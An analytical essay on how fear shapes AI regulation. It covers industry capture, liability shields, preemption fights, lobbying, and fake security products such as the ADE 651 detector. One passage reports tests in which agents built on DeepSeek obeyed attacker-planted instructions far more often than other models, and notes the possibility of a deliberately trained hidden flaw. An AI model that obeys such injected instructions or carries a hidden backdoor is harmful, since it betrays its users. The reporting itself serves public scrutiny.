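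Congress could make an exemption harder to abuse by copying part of the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government sponsor an agreement among competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for actions they take under it. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An AI agreement could cover only pauses on models that fail a specified test, and outsiders could verify both the failure and the pause. Such an exemption would be much less useful to companies that only wanted to save money.

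### Trading a certificate for legal protection

AI companies worry about liability as well as antitrust law. If a model injures someone, the victim may sue the developer, and a court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Because the technology is so new, nobody knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A liability shield reduces this uncertainty by giving a company that meets an approved standard some protection from lawsuits.

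California's Senate Bill 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would let the state attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to set safety standards and certify AI models that met them. Developers would not have to apply. But if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defense in court.

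A company might accept inspections it would otherwise resist if they gave it a defense against liability. The state would also get help from private experts it couldn't afford to hire. A certificate might reassure customers who would otherwise buy only from the biggest companies, as websites did after the GDPR took effect.

A company with a liability shield may stop caring about any risk the standard leaves out. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion in harm, which is an average of $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves that chance would prevent an average of $10 million in harm a year. A company that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard. But if the certificate shields the company from all liability and the standard doesn't include the safeguard, the company can save $5 million a year by leaving it out, and the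 public bears an extra $10 million a year in expected harm.

A complete liability shield is only as good as the certification standard behind it, and AI standards can go out of date in months. A weaker shield would treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care but let the victim try to prove otherwise. The law could also reasonably deny protection to a developer that hid test results from the certifier. These limits would make the shield less valuable to companies, so fewer might volunteer for certification.

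The threat of a lawsuit, however, gives a company too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion in damage, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. A strict standard could do more to prevent such events. A liability shield would also take less from the public in these cases than it would for ordinary injuries, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, where the courts work reasonably well for victims.

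SB 813 would allow several certifiers to compete for developers' business. If one were more lenient, developers might choose it, and the others would feel pressure to loosen their standards too. The attorney general could withdraw approval of a certifier, but would first have to notice that the certifier's standards had slipped.

### Chemical plants, brokers and nuclear reactors

Research on older industries gives some idea of whether companies can police each other. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry, which feared strict new laws, launched a program called Responsible Care. Members of the industry's trade association had to promise to follow its codes on pollution, worker safety and accidents. In the early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that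 broke the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each chemical plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without meeting its standards.

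Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the records don't show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and still found that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study, they found that participation reduced accidents by more than two thirds. This is likely because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. AI companies may similarly cooperate well to prevent thefts of their models, which hurt them directly, and less well to prevent harm to other people.

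FINRA has the penalties that Responsible Care lacked, but its results are still mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) examined public records on about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

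Customers can look up a broker's record in a FINRA database, but brokers can ask arbitrators to erase complaints from it. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) found in *Deleting Misconduct* that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the erased complaints had been baseless, these brokers should have been about as likely as others to do so. In 2023 FINRA tightened the procedure with the SEC's approval, and a panel of three specially trained arbitrators must now usually agree unanimously to erase a complaint.

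Kahn also reports complaints from people who know FINRA well. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers, identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label for risky firms. FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year.

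A government agency might not have done better. In the mid-2010s FINRA inspected about half of its member firms each year, while the SEC inspected only about a tenth of the investment advisers it supervised directly. The SEC also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, despite repeated warnings. FINRA's record supports the narrower criticism that a body dependent on its members can inspect them often and still be slow to warn the public about them.

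Nuclear power provides the best case for self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. INPO has shown the ratings to an annual meeting of chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s.

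INPO can't take credit for all of that, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules during the same period. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the two depended on each other. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Both INPO and the NRC also had failures. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate almost all the way through the reactor lid before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

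INPO's members took it seriously mainly because one bad accident could have shut down the whole industry, which is what the title of Rees's book refers to. AI companies might come to feel the same way, since the public may not distinguish between them after a disaster. But most nuclear companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could share their best ideas without losing a customer, and regulators often let them pass the cost of improvements on to households. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer from a rival would learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors from outside the industry, who would be harder to find. It would also need an agency like the NRC that could order shutdowns.

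### The coalition letter and the case for private governance

On September 16, 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed the companies' work on a standards body, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked that any federal law have the government set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, and they called for mandatory audits by independent evaluators. The signers include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

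The letter uses the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts to argue that voluntary promises reach only as far as the companies allow. The research on Responsible Care and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom support that argument. Most of the signers are advocacy groups with no obvious way to make money from the standards, although some might attract more donations or influence. FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI models, could gain work from mandatory audits. That possible gain is a reason to check who would qualify as an auditor, but it doesn't make voluntary audits any better.

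Supporters of private governance reply that the government may not be able to do the job. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government sets goals and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to meet them. Such regulators can pay more than the government does and change a test in days. Recent turnover at the Commerce Department's AI testing center helps this argument, since a private body with its own money and a long-term charter might keep its director longer. Kahn reports that the center's head resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

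The two sides disagree more about who decides what counts as passing than about who runs the tests, since private experts could design and run tests under either plan. A government that can't hire enough testers could still set the level of risk it will accept, order a company to fix a problem and punish one that refuses. The NRC had these powers when INPO's criticism wasn't enough, and companies have the most to gain by denying them to the government.

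The letter also asks Congress to let states go further than the federal standard. Without that permission, a private body could become the only regulator that frontier developers have to satisfy. If that body were lenient, California or New York could not pass stricter laws in response, and the companies would be better off than with no federal law at all.

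## Fear used to block, weaken or redirect rules

Companies can also use fear to weaken or block rules at the public's expense, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. Lobbyists warn that regulation will put startups out of business, eliminate jobs or let China get ahead in AI. These warnings may be right, so they need the same checks as warnings about engineered viruses or runaway models.

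### What experts feared

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, asking experts in government, research and civil society what capture of AI policy might look like. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and rules that bind the businesses using a model but not its developer. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered much. One said AI companies had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other thought barriers to entry made little difference when a single training run costs a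 billion dollars. That argument is better, but it doesn't apply to companies that build smaller models.

The experts also named the channels of influence they considered important:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, testify and meet with officials | 13 |
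| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies share flattering facts and withhold others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favors to politicians | 4 |

These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting is also hard to distinguish from honest persuasion, because an engineer who convinces a senator of something true has influenced the agenda too. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues caution against declaring it captured while the debate continues, and they question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests.

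*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) points to a risk in moving rules from developers to their customers. It analyzes a mathematical game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model, and finds that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Moving the rules can sound reasonable because a customer such as a hospital knows more than the developer about how its doctors will use the model.

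Suppose that without a rule, the developer would bring a model to a safety level of 5 and the specialist would raise it to 6. A new rule requires the specialist's product to reach 5. The developer might then stop at 3, and the specialist might raise it only to 5 instead of 6. In the game, suitable standards for both firms avoid this problem and can improve both safety and performance.

### Counting capture in the news

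In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage for signs of industry influence. They listed 27 patterns, ranging from private meetings with officials to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate or research, and what they call "elusion of law," which includes ignoring or stretching copyright, privacy, antitrust and labor laws.

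About half the articles also contained a justification for such conduct. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an AI race, were the next most common.

News articles are a poor guide to how often each tactic occurs. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built by sharing articles with one another. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in 3 percent of the Reuters stories. A copyright lawsuit produces public documents that a reporter can quote, but a lobbyist's private meeting usually produces none. A company may also say something different in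 a private meeting from what it says in public.

The labels also depended on judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, although they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Some of their 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company that ignores copyright law, for example, may harm the public without changing any rule.

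### The argument from losing to China

The China argument is that safety rules slow American developers down, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the harms those rules prevent. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who teaches at Peking University, quotes this and similar warnings from officials and companies and identifies three assumptions behind them: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer on balance.

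Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. The United States had few rules for AI developers at the time, so regulation can hardly have been the main reason the gap shrank. But a small lead can also be a reason to hurry, because a short delay is enough to lose it.

Much of his evidence on the second assumption comes from research on environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI models go out of date much faster than power plants, so a delay could hurt an AI developer more. Whether the third assumption holds depends on the danger. An American model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon threatens Americans even if China is far behind, whereas a lead in military AI could protect them. The China argument is therefore stronger against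 some rules than others, and people have used it for different purposes.

**Chinese models.** OpenAI's March 2025 submission called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download for free. DeepSeek also sold access to it for about $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. A ban would have helped OpenAI and other American developers and hurt businesses that wanted a cheap model. OpenAI used the fear of China to seek both these restrictions on a competitor and, in the same document, relief from state AI laws for itself.

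The security concern had some basis. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China, where the government can compel companies to hand it over. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing center reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. The center belongs to a government that promotes American AI, but others can repeat its tests because the model is public.

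Not all of these problems call for a ban. A company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. Rules on data transfers, along with a ban in sensitive places such as power grids, would address much of the danger and preserve more competition. A hidden flaw that someone deliberately trained into the model would be harder to rule out, which is the best argument for going further.

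**Chips.** Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disagreed over export controls. In April 2025 Anthropic backed a Biden administration rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips and asked the government to tighten parts of it. It cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy belly and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales." Customs officers had reported both cases, but the smuggled goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a more serious scheme to send at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

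Nvidia sold $17 billion worth of products in China in its 2025 fiscal year, about 13 percent of its revenue, so it had a lot to lose. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and it would face weaker competitors if Chinese developers had fewer chips. Each company also made a security argument that supported its commercial interest. Anthropic argued that chips would help China build dangerous AI, while Nvidia argued that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market and help it become a stronger rival.

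There is good evidence that the controls hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls haven't stopped China from producing strong models such as Kimi K3, but nobody knows how much better those models would be with unlimited chips. Nvidia's warning about Huawei may prove right in the long run, but China was trying to replace American chips years before the controls began and would probably have continued even if Nvidia had kept selling there.

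**State laws.** In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass something similar, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Developers and their investors stood to gain from a moratorium. So did businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or set prices, since it would have covered many of the laws that applied to them.

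The China argument is weakest here. If state safety laws cost a developer $30 million a year, as in the earlier example, and it spends $10 billion a year on research, compliance costs about as much as one day of research. Fifty conflicting laws could cost far more, and a state law that delayed every new model by months could seriously damage an American lead. That would justify overriding such a law, but not a state's rules on deepfakes or on chatbots for children, which have little to do with the balance of power between the United States and China.

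### Preemption

Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents that. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious accident and a state gives them three. The state's three-day deadline still applies if the federal law is a floor, but developers there get the full 15 days if it is a ceiling.

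In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. It would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, though state attorneys general could have enforced the new standards.

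In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

A law with such duties differs greatly from a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them. Still, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption.

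That judgment depends on laws that states haven't passed yet. If the federal duties are worth 10 to the public and the state laws they displace are worth 4, the public gains 6. But if the states would also have passed new laws worth 8 during the three years, the public loses 2. A supporter who expects Congress to keep its law up to date will value those future state laws less than someone who has watched Congress fail for years to pass a general privacy law.

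In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte and Trahan had since turned part of the draft into the narrower FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan went further on November 19, calling for a floor that would let more protective state laws survive. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, if a state demanded faster accident reports but for fewer kinds of accident, a developer could argue in court that the state's law protects people less.

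By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither the draft nor the bill. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance for a federal standard. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law would also have to get past President Trump's veto. Both sides therefore have a reason to accept a compromise, though either could block it.

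The administration has meanwhile tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But threats can lead states to change their laws even if the threats would fail in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The center complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already been arguing over the old law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

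### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also fend off regulation by pointing to their own safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. One is "avoidance," in which a company uses a protective technique to avoid being covered by an existing law. For instance, Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an online ad later bought the product in a store. Because neither company could read the other's customer records, they could argue that they weren't sharing personal data, although Google still learned whether its ads worked.

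In "change," a company uses safety work to influence future laws. Developers say their tests of dangerous abilities are rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies but too new to write into law. Yew and Judge argue that this combination keeps regulation voluntary. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies adopt them only for this purpose.

One of Yew and Judge's main examples is a letter that Dario Amodei of Anthropic sent to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Amodei concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He also called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early," which can sound like an excuse for delay when read alone. The words that Yew and Judge quote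 include a point in the bill's favor, which is that it would push companies to invest in the science. Newsom vetoed the bill.

An earlier letter fits their theory better. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned new agency and limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred, arguing that such a new field needed experiments more than prescriptive enforcement. The legislators mostly agreed, so an argument about immature science did help weaken the bill.

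If a company isn't just using the immaturity of the science as an excuse, it should accept stricter rules as the science matures. Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, which counts in its favor. The draft Great American AI Act would have required safety frameworks much like the companies' own, which suggests that voluntary policies don't always keep binding rules away. Companies still influence the rules when the law copies their policies, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies might want this in order to raise their rivals' costs.

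### Money on both sides

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million, though it also lobbied on many other subjects. Lobbying disclosures rarely show how much a company spent on a particular bill or what it asked for.

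Election spending soon grew much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates), reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework rather than a patchwork of state laws. Early in 2026, Meta was planning to spend $65 million on state elections through its own groups.

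On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. An AI company therefore helps fund one of the leading opponents of preemption, though that doesn't make his objections wrong. All these sums date from before the main campaign season, so they understate what both sides had spent by the November election.

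Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors. A group that wants to defeat a supporter of AI rules can use whichever fear moves voters most, and in a Democratic primary, fear of deportations may move more voters than fear of AI.

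The spending is small compared with what investors have at stake. Smith notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the November election. Shares fall for many reasons, but if the prospect of stricter AI rules caused even 1 percent of that drop, it cost investors $25 billion, or 200 times what Leading the Future raised in 2025. Under Stigler's theory, people with so much at stake should spend heavily on politics. The money may not change votes, though, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

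### Politicians who profit from a threat

Stigler described companies that seek favors from politicians. Fred McChesney, an economist and lawyer, pointed out in 1987 that politicians can also start the exchange. They threaten a rule or tax that would hurt an industry, collect contributions from companies that want to stop it, and then let the proposal die. McChesney called this rent extraction. The companies have paid to keep what they already had, but an outsider who sees no new law may conclude that nothing happened.

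Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The company would rationally pay up to $30 million to remove the threat. A politician who killed the bill for good could collect only once, so it may be more profitable to bring it back every few years. For the same reason, a temporary benefit can be worth more to politicians than a permanent one. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act draft had a good justification, since nobody knows what AI will require in 2029. The limit would also have let Congress offer the industry preemption again when the first term expired.

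One of McChesney's examples was a federal rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. Congress gave itself the power to veto such rules in 1980. Dealers greatly increased their political contributions and asked Congress to veto this one, which it did in 1982. This fits rent extraction, but some members of Congress may have agreed with the dealers. Better evidence would be a sponsor who repeatedly introduced a bill, raised money from the companies it threatened, and never tried to pass it.

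AI gives politicians many opportunities of this kind. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, and fear of AI makes even a bill with little chance of passing look like a serious threat. Most of these bills fail, but so do most bills on any subject, and a legislator may sincerely want a law that colleagues won't support. The number of failed bills is therefore weak evidence of how many were meant to raise money.

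Nvidia's chip sales are a clearer example of a government charging a company to lift a restriction. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. In August it agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, for 25 percent. This differs somewhat from what McChesney described, because the money was to go to the government and not to a politician's campaign. But a payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. The government was either accepting money to allow dangerous sales or using a security fear to take a share of Nvidia's profits from safe ones.

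## Security products that do not protect

A company can also profit from fear without asking the government for a rule or an exemption, by selling protection to people who have no good way to tell whether it works. The hospital that bought ankle bracelets for newborns got a working alarm, but armies, airports and schools have bought products that did much less than the sellers claimed.

### Why useless protection sells

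In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what they called credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. A shopper can see a shirt's color before buying it, and a diner can judge a restaurant by eating there. But in one of Darby and Karni's examples, the removal of an appendix, the patient feels the same afterward whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

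Protection against rare attacks is a credence good for most buyers, meaning they can't easily judge how well it works even after using it. Suppose a school has a 1 percent chance of a serious attack each year and buys a scanner that is supposed to halve that chance. The school has about a 95 percent chance of going ten years without an attack if the scanner works, and about a 90 percent chance if it does nothing. The principal therefore learns very little from ten years without an attack, although they may feel like proof. Even an attack wouldn't prove the scanner useless, because a good scanner misses some weapons.

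George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains how this hurts honest sellers. (A lemon is a car with hidden defects.) Suppose a working detector costs $1,000 to make and is worth $1,500 to a buyer, while a fake costs $50 to make and is worth nothing. If half the detectors on sale are fakes and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $750, the average value. The makers of working detectors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realize that only fakes remain, they stop buying.

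Security products that do not protect often keep selling, partly because the person who chooses them may want something besides protection. After an attack, an official can point to a scanner, even a useless one, but would have to explain why they had bought nothing. The official is also usually spending other people's money. Once the scanner is in place, the official has little reason to test it, since a bad result would only be embarrassing.

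### A bomb detector with nothing inside

The ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a swiveling antenna. It had no battery and supposedly ran on the user's static electricity. Its British seller, James McCormick, had no scientific training and had modeled the device on a novelty golf-ball finder. He claimed it could detect explosives, drugs and ivory from far away. Judge Richard Hone's sentencing remarks, *R -v- James McCormick* (2013), put sales at more than 7,000 devices, for between $2,500 and $30,000 each. Each device cost less than $50 to make. One invoice showed sales of more than $38 million to Iraq, where soldiers and police used the devices at checkpoints.

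The ADE 651's antenna swung when the operator's wrist tilted slightly, often without the operator noticing, so it tended to point wherever the operator already suspected a bomb. A demonstration could look impressive if the operator knew where the explosives were. The device was a credence good only for buyers who didn't test it, because a blind test would have exposed it in an afternoon. A buyer could have hidden explosives in one of ten boxes without telling the operator which one, asked the operator to find them, and repeated this five times. Someone guessing would get all five right about once in 100,000 tries. United Nations peacekeepers in Lebanon, who had bought five of the devices, tested them for two days and found them unfit for use.

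The inspector general of Iraq's Interior Ministry investigated the device in 2008 and advised against buying it. The general who ran the ministry's bomb squad vouched for it in public, and a court later convicted him of taking millions of dollars in bribes from McCormick. Nobody had to exaggerate the danger, because bombs were killing people in Baghdad all the time. That danger made the purchases easy to defend, but bribery probably explains some of them better than fear does.

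A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013 for selling fake bomb detectors, and Judge Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* reports the prosecution's argument that truck bombs had passed through checkpoints that used the device before they hit two ministries. The defense replied that the checkpoints also had other equipment and that nobody had shown the device caused deaths. Hone accepted that no one could prove it had caused a particular death, but he thought it had very probably contributed to some. Harm will be even harder to prove for a product that works some of the time than it was for this device, which had nothing inside.

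Later in 2013 a British court also sentenced Gary Bolton to seven years in prison for selling a similar device called the GT200. Some Iraqi checkpoints still had fake detectors in July 2016, when the prime minister ordered the police to stop using them after a bombing in Baghdad.

### Body scanners and the 2015 tests

American airports bought real equipment, but much of it in a hurry. On December 25, 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. A metal detector could not have found the explosives. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, responded by raising the number of full-body scanners it planned to buy from 878 to 1,800.

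*Aviation Security*, testimony by Lord (2010) of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, pointed out that the TSA had not compared the scanners' benefits with their costs, and that it was unclear whether a scanner would have caught the Detroit bomb. At about $170,000 each, the 922 additional machines would cost roughly $157 million, and staffing them could add up to $2.4 billion over their lifetime. The TSA had made a worse mistake in 2006, when it sent 101 machines that puffed air at passengers to 36 airports before showing that they worked in practice. It did test the scanners first, and its officials said the scanners performed as well as a physical search.

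Michael Chertoff, who ran the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, until January 2009, was one of the most vocal advocates of more scanners. *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust* (Kindy, 2010) reported that he gave dozens of interviews after the attempted bombing but made little mention that a scanner manufacturer was a client of his consulting firm. He disclosed the connection on CNN when asked, according to *Group slams Chertoff on scanner promotion* (2010).

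The client was Rapiscan. Huffington Post's *Fear Pays* reports that Chertoff was already promoting the technology in 2005, when his department ordered its first five scanners from the company, so he may have believed in scanners long before he had a client who sold them. The TSA had also planned to buy hundreds before he gave the interviews. Still, viewers had reason to seek a second opinion because of his conflict of interest, which most of them didn't know about.

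The Intercept's *TSA Body Scanner Lobbyist Now Overseeing Spending on TSA Security* (2015) reports that Rapiscan lost its TSA contract in 2013 after failing to deliver software to protect passengers' privacy. Two years later one of its lobbyists joined the staff of the congressional subcommittee that oversees the TSA's budget.

By then the scanners were in wide use, and undercover teams could test the whole checkpoint. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The sample is small, but if the attempts were typical, the true detection rate was probably no higher than 12 percent.

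Ordinary auditors with no special knowledge or training carried out the new tests at eight airports, the department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015). The tests therefore didn't fit the excuse the TSA's head had given after an earlier failure, that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The exact results were classified, but Roth said they were consistent across every airport and blamed the technology, the procedures and human error. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that screeners did much better when the TSA's local staff ran tests than when outside contractors did. The local tests may have been easier, or the screeners may have known they were coming.

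### How much protection is worth the price

A measure that often fails can still be worth having if it is cheap or the danger is large. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, worked out a way to check. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) define the net benefit of a security measure as

p × L × R − C

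where p is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the measure, L is the loss from an attack, R is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is its yearly cost. Nobody knows p for terrorism, so they turn the question around and ask how large p would have to be for the measure to break even. The answer is C divided by L × R.

They estimate that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year, that an attack would cause between $2 billion and $50 billion in losses, and that the scanners reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, $26 billion and 7.5 percent, the scanners would be worth their cost only if the chance of a successful attack from an American airport without them were at least about 62 percent a year, or more than one attack every two years. Terrorists have not carried out a successful attack on an American airliner since 2001.

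The result depends heavily on R, the share of the risk that scanners remove. Stewart and Mueller set it low because scanners may miss some explosives, other security measures may stop the bomber, and many bombs fail. If scanners removed half the risk, they would break even at one attack every 11 years. Assuming a larger loss also changes the result. Someone who thinks another attack could lead to a war costing $500 billion would accept the scanners if they prevented one attack every 31 years.

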